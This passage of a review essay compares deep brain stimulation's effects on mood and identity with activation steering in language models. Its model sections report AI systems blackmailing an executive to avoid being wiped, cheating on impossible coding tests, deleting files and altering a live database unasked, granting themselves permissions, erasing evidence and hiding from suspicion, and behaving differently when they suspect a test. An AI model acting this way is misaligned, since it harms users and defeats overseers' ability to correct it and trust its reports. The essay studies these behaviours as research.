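| Right contact 1 lowered to 2.8 volts | −3 | 4 |
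| Return to baseline settings | 46 | 3 |

When the left contact was turned on, the patient immediately felt ecstatic, paced the room, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. He became relatively calm again at the baseline settings.

This is good evidence that stimulation changed this man's mood, because the change appeared and disappeared with the settings while his medication stayed the same. It also points to the left side, where changing the settings moved the score by 47 points, compared with 8 on the right. But the two sides may have acted together. The team never tested the left side with the right side off, because the patient was in significant distress and they decided against further tests. The clinicians had first attributed the mood change to the right side, when they included this patient in an earlier series, *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's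 Disease*.

Anatomy only partly explains the case. Scans showed both leads in the intended part of the nucleus. A computer model of the current suggested that on the left it had spread beyond that part into the limbic part, but the current on the right covered about as much of the limbic part and barely affected his mood. A single case cannot show whether the left side matters in general, whether this man's brain was unusual, or whether the model was wrong.

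### Where stimulation produces euphoria

A series of 70 patients can help with the question of location. In *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed the patients' first programming sessions, a month after surgery. Clinicians had tested each contact by raising the voltage in steps of 0.2 or 0.5 volts, up to 3.5 volts. In 22 patients, stimulating at least one contact produced a hypomanic state within a minute.

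The voltage that triggered the state ranged from 0.5 to 3 volts. Some patients only smiled or burst into laughter. One sang in the laboratory, another showed off his stock trading records, and the man with the 0.5-volt threshold invited the doctors to a meal and showed them his collection of ancient coins. The state disappeared soon after the clinicians switched off the current, but the improvement in movement lasted longer.

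The contacts responsible were almost evenly divided between the left side (13) and the right (11), which counts against a general rule that the left side is responsible. Their positions also did not fit neatly with the usual explanation that current reaches the limbic part of the nucleus. Of the 12 contacts whose positions Chen and colleagues could reconstruct from scans, only three lay at a border of the limbic part, and four did not touch the nucleus. The limbic explanation may still be right, because current spreads beyond the contact, but the contact's position alone does not establish it.

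In 13 of the 24 cases, the contact that produced the euphoria was also the one clinicians chose for long-term treatment, because it gave the best relief of movement symptoms with the fewest side effects. The best contact for treatment can therefore also produce an off-target effect at a different voltage or after a different length of time. The tests lasted only a few minutes, and Chen and colleagues do not know whether these patients were more likely to have mood problems later.

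The team found a possible warning sign in the brain's electrical rhythms, which they had recorded at each depth during surgery. The depth with the strongest theta rhythm (4 to 7 cycles per second) correlated with the depth of the contact that produced euphoria, with a coefficient of 0.68. Age, sex, length of illness and symptoms before surgery did not distinguish the patients who became hypomanic from the others.

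### How common it is, and how clinicians reverse it

*Mania induced by STN-DBS...* (Prange, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides the best single estimate of incidence. Of 111 consecutive patients followed for a year at two centres, 18 (16%) developed mania. Seventeen of the 18 were men, and 15 were receiving stimulation through contacts in the lower inner part of the subthalamic nucleus.

Other figures differ mainly because researchers counted different things. Chen and colleagues' 31% includes patients who smiled for a few minutes during a test. The earlier chart review, which included the man on the video, found raised mood in 9 of 82 patients (11%). Most of those episodes were too mild or too brief to meet the criteria for mania or hypomania. The rate can be much higher in small trials for obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive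 compulsive disorder* lists hypomanic symptoms in 2 of 4, 4 of 8 and 3 of 8 patients in three such trials.

A case report cannot give any of these rates, because it leaves out the patients who received the same settings and felt nothing unusual. Journals also have more reason to publish dramatic reactions, such as a patient grabbing an examiner's leg, than mild ones, such as a smile.

When stimulation causes mania or hypomania, clinicians usually reverse it by lowering the amplitude or moving the current to a higher contact. Lellis, Herbas and da Silva (2024) reviewed 11 studies in *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* and found these methods in several case reports. In one patient, mania with psychosis faded over three days after clinicians moved the stimulation upwards. In another, hypomania came under control 48 hours after they cut the frequency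 from 130 to 5 pulses per second. A third patient needed stimulation low in the nucleus because the higher site no longer controlled his movement, so his doctors left the current where it was and treated the hypomania with drugs.

Mania can continue after stimulation stops, as it did for six weeks in one man whose clinicians had switched the stimulation off completely. He needed hospital care, lithium and an antipsychotic. His clinicians then gradually reintroduced the stimulation, and he had no psychiatric symptoms. Lellis and colleagues mention lasting changes in the stimulated circuits as a possible explanation.

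All of this advice rests on few patients. The studies of mania and hypomania in the review by Lellis and colleagues cover six people in total. Prange and colleagues studied 18 patients, and the mania resolved within a month in 12 of them. But their clinicians moved the stimulation, reduced the patients' dopamine drugs and often added an antipsychotic, so no one can tell how much each step contributed.

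The mood change can also reverse over time. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found that early hypomania tended to resolve, while apathy and depression became the main concerns after the first year. In one cohort, the share of patients with apathy rose from 3% before surgery to 25% about six years later. By then, doctors had usually reduced the patients' medication, which can itself cause apathy.

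### Emotion steering in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. They give steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's usual length, so at a strength of 0.05 the added vector is 5% of that length.

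One test put the model in the role of a company's email assistant. It learned that it was about to be wiped and that the executive responsible was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another test, the model had to write a function that sums a list faster than is realistically possible. It could admit this or cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. Without steering, it cheated 30% of the time.

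| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% as the researchers raised the calm vector's strength from −0.1 to 0.1.

These effects are large for a small intervention, and they do not depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail. With steering towards "angry", the rate rose up to a strength of about 0.025 and then fell, because at 0.1 the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

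Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also had side effects. It made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user was afraid that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely explained coincidence and memory bias, but with the "loving" vector applied at a strength of 0.1, it told the user not to fear their "gift".

When Anthropic announced the study, it suggested that strengthening representations of calm might make models less likely to write code that cheats. Its next investigation, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a reason for caution. Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. The investigation examines why early versions sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database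 when the user had only asked a question about it.

The researchers took real transcripts from inside the company, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue it many times. They added a steering vector at every token and counted how often the model stopped to reason in writing and how often it went on to do something destructive. They tried many vectors and found three groups with reliable effects.

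| Vectors | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Rigorous personas (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer |

The card's text does not state the steering strength for this experiment, and the rates appear only in a chart. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, estimates from the chart that destructive actions rose by about 4 percentage points for positive emotions and fell by 5 to 6 points for the other two groups. These effects are modest compared with the blackmail results, and the changes from the unsteered model are probably smaller, because the figures compare steering towards a vector with steering away from it.

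The effect is probably real, however, because a general disturbance of the model could not easily push behaviour in opposite directions depending on the vector. Anthropic also found the same pattern in transcripts without steering, with stronger positive-emotion activations and weaker negative ones in the steps before a destructive action. But Anthropic describes only the groups that worked, so readers cannot tell how many plausible vectors in the panel had no effect.

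Relaxation made one model more destructive, while calm made another less likely to cheat. The models and vectors differed, but the tasks may also explain the contrast. In the tests on Sonnet 4.5, the model was under pressure and could escape it by cheating, so removing the pressure helped. In the coding transcripts, the model was already proceeding with its work, and the problem was that it did not hesitate. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, no emotion is safe to amplify in every situation.

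The same card shows that a feature's name can be a poor guide to the effect of steering it. One sparse autoencoder feature, which stands for unsafe and risky code, was active in a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strengthening the feature reduced the searching because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but because the model did the task in the ordinary way. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the action and disapproval of it, with the disapproval dominating at high strengths.

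### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that emotions drive any of these results. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from stories about desperate characters will also capture the common features of desperate situations, such as having few options left. On this view, the model responds to the kind of situation it is in, and the emotion vector works only because it overlaps with the model's representation of that situation.

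Several findings fit this reading well. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a character trait, yet both made Mythos Preview more careful, which makes sense if both signal a situation that calls for care. The model's "desperate" activation rose when it was stuck on a task and fell as soon as it found a way forward, even a dishonest one. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation, it cheated, but its text was composed and showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from calm produced just as much cheating on the same task, along with outbursts in capital letters.

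Other parts of the argument are weaker. Peiris finds it odd under the emotional view that "satisfied" activations rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, but a person who wrongly believes they have finished a proof is satisfied too. The situational view is also very flexible, since almost any behaviour fits some description of the situation.

Peiris proposes a test that uses episodes Anthropic has already recorded. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and wrote the code to erase the evidence. In another, it came across the answer to its task by accident, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic analysed both episodes with a sparse autoencoder and found that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but it did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If that activity did not change during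 the episodes, a monitor that tracks only emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

That would be worth knowing, and Anthropic could easily find out, but it would not quite settle the dispute. The claim that desperation drives cheating does not imply that every deception has an emotion behind it, so flat readings during concealment would leave the cheating results unexplained. To test those results more directly, Peiris suggests checking whether features for cheating become active before the desperation vector rises. If they do, desperation is more likely to be a by-product. Steering with the situation while holding the emotion fixed, and the reverse, would provide better evidence than either test, if anyone can separate the two.

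Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors respond to the emotions of a user, a fictional character or the assistant itself, and that they track the emotion in the current passage rather than a lasting mood. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that successful steering doesn't show that a model has emotions of its own, since a concept of fear can influence text simply because the model uses it to predict text. Sofroniew and colleagues also don't claim that the model feels anything.

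*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that emotion vectors in two small open models also line up from unpleasant to pleasant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a similar layout in a model without assistant training, but did not test steering. Any model that has learned how people write about emotions would probably arrange them this way, so these replications do not show what drives a model's behaviour.

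### Suppressing the awareness of being tested

Developers also use steering to measure how models behave. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic therefore weakens the model's internal representation of being tested and repeats the test. It had done this with earlier models before Mythos Preview.

For Mythos Preview, the researchers computed three vectors from pairs of matched prompts. One represents whether an agent recognises that it is being tested, one whether anyone is monitoring its output, and one whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is unobserved. They subtracted each vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 equals the average length of the activations in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or odd output stayed negligible. As a control, they steered with vectors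 from harmless pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

With the vectors suppressed, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. The largest change was that it became more willing to help users with harmful requests. It also followed harmful instructions from its operator somewhat more often, and its average deception score rose slightly, although no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. The control vectors' effects were smaller or not significant.

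The result has two possible explanations. The more obvious one is that ordinary tests make the model look a little safer than it is. The other is that suppressing these vectors directly weakens the model's caution. A vector for suspecting a test may overlap with one for suspecting the user, and a less suspicious model would help more people with harmful requests whether or not it thought it was being tested. Goyal and Daumé, and Li and colleagues, found that steering for unrelated purposes can make models easier to jailbreak, so the second explanation is realistic. Vectors about trains cannot rule it out, because they have nothing to do with suspicion.

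Anthropic's measurements make the second explanation harder to dismiss. Only 7.6% of the model's turns in these tests showed clear signs that it suspected a test, and another 9.4% were ambiguous, but the steering applied to every turn. Researchers could compare the steering's effect on scenarios where the unsteered model shows signs of suspicion with its effect on scenarios where the model shows none. If harmful compliance rises equally in both, most of the increase is an off-target effect of the steering.

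### How far the parallel goes

The model's deletion of files under positive-emotion steering resembles hypomania. In both cases, an intervention that raised a measure of positive feeling also made careless actions more likely, while the output remained fluent. The most substantial similarity is reduced deliberation before acting. Chen and colleagues point out that the STN helps people hold back a response when their options conflict, and that stimulation may remove this restraint. In Mythos Preview, positive-emotion vectors reduced the written reasoning in which the model might have identified a risk.

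However, "positive" states can differ greatly in energy. Hypomania is pleasant and highly energetic, while the vectors Anthropic names, "peaceful" and "relaxed", represent pleasant states that are low in energy. A peaceful patient would not worry a clinician. A vector for elation or exuberance would be a closer counterpart to hypomania, but the card does not report one by name. Researchers could test whether the difference in energy matters by comparing energetic and quiet emotions that are equally pleasant.

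The word "impulsive" is just as imprecise. The patients grabbed people, overshared and burst out laughing, often with no apparent goal, whereas the model pursued the user's goal too hard. Even among patients, the term covers several kinds of behavior, and Pomes and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulation made people take fewer risks in a gambling task.

It is also unclear in both records whether mood causes the recklessness. The man in the video laughed and kicked during an earlier episode while denying any euphoria, so the current may have affected his mood and his self-control separately. These effects are difficult to separate in a patient but fairly easy to separate in a model. Researchers could steer towards a positive emotion while requiring the same amount of written reasoning before each action as without steering. If the destructive actions return to their usual rate,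 the lost deliberation was responsible, and a developer could restore it without changing the emotion vectors.

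## Interviews and cohort studies of identity after deep brain stimulation

Most of the mood changes in the previous section lasted minutes, days or weeks. Some patients who have lived with deep brain stimulation for months or years report a broader change, saying they have become a different person. The phrase has several meanings, and researchers who disagree about how often this happens are sometimes measuring different things.

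### Four senses of identity

The most basic sense is numerical identity, which means being the same individual over time. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, describes two main theories of it. One holds that a person remains the same individual as long as the same human animal is alive. The other, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, requires an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. The chain holds if each day has at least half as many links to the next as there are in nearly everyone's life. Losing numerical identity would mean that the person who consented to surgery no longer existed, and DBS is very unlikely to cause this on either theory.

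A second sense is narrative identity, the life story through which people understand who they are. The philosopher Marya Schechtman sets two conditions for such a story: the person must be able to explain how its parts are connected, and it must fit the facts. She argues that DBS can make the first condition hard to meet, because a patient may have no explanation for a sudden new desire other than the stimulation. The philosopher Françoise Baylis replies that the patient's own decision to have the treatment can serve as the explanation.

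Identity can also mean a person's characteristic traits, such as how sociable or careful they usually are. The last sense is authenticity, or whether a state feels like one's own. People can dislike a trait and still recognise it as theirs, or enjoy a feeling that seems alien.

*Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) describes "Adrian", a patient whose case shows how DBS can change one kind of identity and leave another unchanged. He developed obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) at 13 and lived with it for nearly 50 years. After surgery, he estimated that he had lost about 95% of his compulsions. Within minutes of the device being switched on, someone remarked that he seemed completely different, and he agreed. He became more open and spontaneous, and his taste in music moved from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash.

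Adrian's traits had changed, but he was still numerically the same man, with the same memories and marriage. His life story now had a break, since he called his self before the operation "Adrian-1" and his self after it "Adrian-2". He had begun to connect the two by noticing habits he shared with his father. He also felt more authentic, because he believed this was who he would have been without OCD.

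Adrian's wife was glad that he suffered less, but felt he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and missed signs that he was annoying people. Clinicians tried other stimulation settings, but the compulsions returned immediately. Nobody can say for certain whether Adrian or his wife is right about who he really is, because he had never been an adult without OCD before the stimulation.

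### What patients say in interviews

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients with OCD between 6 and 91 months after surgery to place electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. They asked the patients whether they felt, thought or acted differently and whether they had changed as a person, without defining "person". Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself.

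The patient who felt less herself had become short-tempered and could no longer do several things at once, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that these changes were new. Her sex drive had also increased greatly, and it felt as if it belonged to someone standing next to her. Changing the stimulation settings corrected that, and she said "now it's me again".

Another patient, "Janet", disliked much of what had changed. She spoke her mind more, lost friends over it and took less interest in other people. But she thought this was who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. A questionnaire covering only whether patients liked their changes would not have distinguished Janet's new bluntness from the other patient's sex drive.

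De Haan and colleagues chose patients to cover as wide a range of experiences as possible, and therapists sometimes recommended people who expressed themselves well, so 13 out of 18 is not an estimate of how common the experience is. The patients had cognitive behavioural therapy alongside DBS, which may explain some of the changes.

An earlier study of Parkinson's disease, by Schüpbach, Agid and colleagues, had much more negative findings. Of 29 patients with STN stimulation, 19 felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. The patients with Parkinson's and those with OCD described some similar changes, including more irritability and more direct speech, but judged them differently. People with OCD seek treatment in order to think and feel differently, and many have been anxious and inhibited since childhood. People with Parkinson's usually want to move better and can compare themselves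 with who they were as adults before the disease, so they may regret the same loss of inhibition that people with OCD find a relief.

Feeling strange to oneself is not always unpleasant. Pugh describes later interviews by Frederic Gilbert's team in which some Parkinson's patients felt that stimulation had damaged their character and left them powerless, while others felt it had restored who they were before the disease.

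The wording of a question can also affect how many patients report a personality change. De Haan and colleagues criticise a study that first asked 27 Parkinson's patients to answer yes or no to whether DBS had changed their personality. Six said yes. Someone who felt "more myself" could reasonably have answered no, and the researchers apparently asked for details only from those who said yes.

In the OCD interviews, patients mostly described changes in how they acted, while their convictions and moral outlook stayed the same. This may not hold for all DBS patients. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) mentions a woman with severe Tourette's syndrome who was pleased to feel more normal after DBS, but whose family worried about changes in her political and religious views. One case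 cannot show that stimulation changed her values, but it is a reason to ask about changes in values after DBS.

### The dispute over the evidence

*Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) describes a search of more than 1,535 articles for evidence that DBS changes personality. It concludes that claims of such changes went beyond the data, although many philosophers were by then writing as though the effect was established. A reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018), reports that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link and that the eight studies that investigated the question had no control group.

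Without a control group, researchers cannot tell whether stimulation caused a change seen after surgery. Patients may struggle to return to work and family life after years of illness, or treatment may expose psychiatric symptoms that the movement disorder had hidden. Gilbert and colleagues therefore called for studies with both treated and untreated comparison groups. In a later reply to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), they added that unsupported claims could frighten patients away from a treatment that would help them.

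Their criticism of the literature is sound, but it doesn't show that personality changes are rare, because without controlled studies the true rate is unknown. They also give great weight to whether stimulation causes a change directly. But a patient who loses a marriage because recovery upset the balance at home has still lost it because of the treatment. Gilbert and colleagues accept in their reply that unintended changes remain a critical ethical concern.

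The imbalance they described persists. Of the 77 papers on the ethics of brain stimulation that Shaw and colleagues reviewed, 65 were opinion pieces or reviews, 10 were interview studies and 2 reported quantitative data. But Shaw and colleagues included only papers that discussed ethics, so they would have missed any trial that measured personality without discussing ethics.

Pugh and colleagues agreed that philosophers needed better data but doubted that the proposed trials could identify the cause. They considered three results that researchers might get by testing a patient with the current on and off.

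| Result | Current on | Current off | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No relief, but personality changes | No personality change | Stimulation changes personality directly |
| B | Relief, but no personality change | No personality change | Relief alone need not change personality |
| C | Relief and personality change | No personality change | Either explanation is possible |

The published cases mostly look like C. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a comparison group that improved just as much, from the same starting point, without DBS. Such patients are hard to find because DBS is usually offered only after other treatments have failed.

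This is a good objection to simple on-off tests, but comparing two effective settings would largely avoid it. Gourisankar and colleagues showed that two sites on the same lead can improve movement equally. If researchers kept patients on each of two equally effective settings for several weeks and personality changed on only one, symptom relief would be unlikely to explain the change. Pugh and colleagues also suggest varying the settings, but to distinguish effects of the intended target from effects of the tissue around it. Comparing two effective settings would not work for patients such as Adrian, who had no second setting that controlled his compulsions.

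Pugh and colleagues also argue that the cause matters less than the change itself, since patients rarely have another treatment to switch to. They assume that knowing the cause would help only in choosing between treatments, but clinicians also have to decide how to help someone who already has the device. If the current is responsible, clinicians can adjust it, as they did for the woman with the unwanted sex drive. If the patient is struggling to adapt to good health, counselling is more likely to help.

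### Measuring traits before and after surgery

Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, sorted the existing studies by the part of personality they measured. Most studies examined broad traits such as extraversion or persistence, and the review found very little evidence that these changed. Fewer studies examined goals and everyday roles, but they fairly consistently found that patients were better able to pursue work, leisure and social life. The handful of interview studies on self-image found changes in both directions.

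The result for traits is weaker than it looks because most of the studies were too small to detect anything but large effects, and only one was a randomised trial. Standard questionnaires can also miss changes that matter to patients. Pugh cites a study in which patients described important changes in interviews, but their questionnaire scores did not reflect them.

In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the strengths of interviews and questionnaires. They approached 58 consecutive Parkinson's patients whom the Cleveland Clinic had approved for surgery and recruited 52, each with a care partner. The partners were mostly spouses and had known the patients for 34 years on average. Forty-nine pairs completed the study. Nearly all the patients received stimulation in the subthalamic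 nucleus (STN).

Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The most common answers concerned positive emotion, such as humour, optimism and friendliness. The patient and the care partner then separately rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic by making a mark on a line. They repeated the ratings 6 and 12 months after surgery.

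Average ratings by both patients and care partners rose over the year and came close to the level that participants remembered from before the illness. Changes in the two sets of ratings were correlated, with coefficients of 0.30 to 0.66.

The researchers then looked at individual patients, counting a change as meaningful if a rating moved by at least one standard deviation in the first six months. By the patients' own ratings, 4 of the 49 had a meaningful loss in at least one characteristic, 23 had a meaningful gain, and 22 had neither. Care partners reported losses in 4 patients and gains in 21. The table shows the patients' ratings, and one patient can appear in several rows.

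| Characteristic | Patients with a loss | Patients with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and curiosity | 2 | 5 |
| Physical abilities | 1 | 7 |
| Self-regulation, such as independence and hard work | 1 | 7 |
| Virtues, such as integrity and loyalty | 1 | 7 |
| Positive emotion, such as humour and optimism | 0 | 7 |
| Kindness and generosity | 0 | 5 |

This is the best evidence so far that most Parkinson's patients keep the characteristics they value. The patients named these characteristics in advance, so nobody could choose favourable ones afterwards, and a second person who knew the patient well gave a similar account. But 49 patients are too few to estimate the risk precisely. Four losses in 49 is 8%, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%.

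Changes in these ratings did not correlate significantly with improvement in movement, which might suggest that the gains did not come from feeling physically better. This finding is less secure because the strongest correlation was 0.26, and the study had good power only for correlations of about 0.34 or more. The movement scores were also taken without medication before surgery and with both medication and stimulation afterwards, so the change in scores does not isolate the effect of DBS.

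The study's most serious limitation is that it had no comparison group of similar patients who did not have surgery. People tend to seek an operation when they are doing badly, so some might have rated themselves higher six months later anyway. But Parkinson's disease gets worse with time, so patients without surgery might have declined, in which case the study understates the benefit. Merner and colleagues think it unlikely that patients raised their ratings to justify the surgery, because so much time had passed, but patients and care partners still know about the operation a year later, and this could affect their ratings.

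The method also tracks only characteristics that the patient was afraid to lose, so it can miss new, unwanted ones. Patients would not list irritability, for example, and the study recorded no change in negative emotions in either direction. A patient who became reckless might have gone unnoticed unless carefulness was on the list. An overall rating of how far the patient had stayed the same since the first symptoms only partly fills this gap, because it does not identify what changed. The participants came from a single centre, and 92% of the patients were white.

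### Disease, medication, surgery or stimulation

If a patient with Parkinson's disease becomes apathetic a year after surgery, the stimulation is only one possible cause. The current may be reaching circuits for emotion and motivation, or the operation itself may have affected the brain. The disease can also cause apathy, and estimates of how many people with Parkinson's are apathetic range from 17 to 70%. So can the cut in medication that often follows successful stimulation. The patient may also have lost a sense of purpose for unrelated reasons.

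For a patient who has become more adventurous, the same causes can work in the opposite direction. Wilt and colleagues note that people with Parkinson's disease tend to be cautious and avoid novelty, so a new interest in adventure may reflect recovery from the illness. Dopamine drugs can cause gambling and hypersexuality, so lowering the dose may hide impulsivity caused by stimulation.

Each cause needs a different comparison. Switching the device off tests the effect of the current. Leaving it off for the first months after surgery, as Tröster and colleagues did for verbal fluency, tests the effect of the operation. A group still waiting for surgery would show the course of the disease. Medication is the hardest to control, because keeping the dose the same after a successful operation could harm the patient. Merner and colleagues' study included none of these comparisons, so it can show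 what happened to patients after treatment but not how much each cause contributed.

Expectation also complicates the results in psychiatric patients. De Haan and colleagues cite a depression trial in which 3 of 15 patients responded to 16 weeks of active stimulation and 2 of 14 responded with the device implanted but inactive. If hope and close attention from a specialist team can relieve depression, they can probably also affect how patients describe themselves.

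### Whether the brain returns to its earlier state

An on-off test assumes that switching off the current restores the brain to its earlier state. If months of stimulation have changed the brain's structure, a personality change could persist with the device off, and researchers might wrongly conclude that stimulation had not caused it.

The most direct evidence of structural change comes from *Deep brain stimulation induces white matter remodeling* (2026), published in *Nature Neuroscience*. Mount Sinai's announcement, *Deep Brain Stimulation Remodels Brain Wiring* (2026), calls it a "landmark depression study", but the subjects were macaque monkeys without depression. PsyPost reports that two received stimulation and a third had the surgery without any current. The study also used brain scans of three other monkeys, which had no surgery, for comparison.

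The researchers stimulated nerve fibres beside the subcallosal cingulate, an area that surgeons target in severe depression. Scans showed that a nearby bundle of fibres involved in mood became more organised. Tissue from the same bundle had more myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and more of the cells that make it. Communication between distant brain areas also changed.

The animals were healthy, so disease could not account for the changes. But two stimulated monkeys are a very small sample, and the study does not show that the changes affect personality or persist after stimulation ends. The Mount Sinai team is now checking whether the same remodelling occurs in people with depression.

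The human evidence is more limited. Van Hartevelt, Cabral and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Plasticity in Human Brain Connectivity*, compared the brain connections of one Parkinson's patient before and after long-term STN stimulation. With a single patient, they could not separate the effects of stimulation from those of surgery or the advancing disease. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that depression returns slowly when patients stop stimulation, which suggests that something in the brain has changed. However, a depressive episode can also develop slowly for reasons unrelated to the device.

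Researchers who steer a finished model can avoid this problem by starting a new conversation for each test.

### Choosing the protected traits in advance

Merner and colleagues' method suggests a test for steered models. Before computing a steering vector, developers would write down the traits they want to preserve and how much loss they would accept in each. If they wanted to make a model more concise, the list might include admitting uncertainty, refusing dangerous requests and being patient with upset users. They would then measure these traits with and without steering.

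Fixing the list of behaviours before testing keeps researchers from testing dozens and reporting only those that stayed stable. It also complements broad surveys like the one by Ong and colleagues, which can reveal unexpected effects but don't establish which of them are unacceptable. Human raters could take the care partner's role by comparing answers blind.

Like the clinical study, a test that only checks a list of traits to preserve would miss unwelcome new ones, so raters should also read pairs of steered and unsteered answers and describe any difference they notice. De Haan and colleagues asked similarly open questions and learned of changes in music, friendships and sex drive that a prepared list would probably have left out.

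Choosing the list is harder to justify for a model than for a patient. Patients have the authority to say what they value in themselves, but developers and users would have to choose for the model and might disagree, as Adrian and his wife did. A model also has no healthy earlier self that steering could restore. The unsteered model is a baseline for measurement, and a departure from it may be an improvement. However, an unsteered copy can easily serve as the comparison group that Merner and colleagues lacked.

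## Experiments on persona and identity drift in models

The simplest way to look for identity drift in a model is to ask a steered copy and an unsteered copy who they are. In the best-known steering experiment, which studied how a model represents ideas, the steered model gave a strange answer to this question.

### Models that claimed to be landmarks

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's publicly released Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers clamped this feature, holding it at ten times the highest value they had seen on ordinary text. Anthropic reports that the model usually answered a question about its physical form with "I have no physical form, I am an AI model", but answered "I am the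 Golden Gate Bridge" when the feature was clamped.

In May 2024, Anthropic let anyone talk to a steered version of Claude for 24 hours. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the Golden Gate Bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce this with Llama 3.1 8B, the model that called itself "a large metal structure" at a strength of 8. That strength is only 1.7 times the Eiffel Tower feature's highest value on ordinary text, 4.77. At 11, the model's business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but it answered "Who are you?" with repetitive gibberish, so no single strength suited both prompts. Matching Anthropic's multiples would require strengths of about 25 to 50, but Louapre found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish.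 He could not explain why Claude had stayed fluent.

Both demonstrations are weak evidence about identity, because a model that brings up a bridge in almost every answer will also bring it up when asked about itself. Golden Gate Claude otherwise still behaved like an assistant, giving advice about money and writing stories on request. To test whether steering can change the character a model presents, researchers need a direction that represents the character rather than a topic.

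### A map of roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role telling the model to play it, and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and a bitter one would answer differently.

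This gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model separated the answers that were fully in character from those in which the model showed some of the role's traits but still identified itself as an AI. For each group with at least ten answers, the researchers computed a role vector by averaging the residual stream at the middle layer over all the tokens in the answers. A role could therefore have two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

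The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and analyst. Each role's position along this direction was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

To locate the default persona, they asked the same questions without assigning a role. On the leading direction, the average default answer lay near the end occupied by evaluators and analysts, 3% of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles covered. It was less extreme on each of the next nine directions, at least 27% of the way in from either edge.

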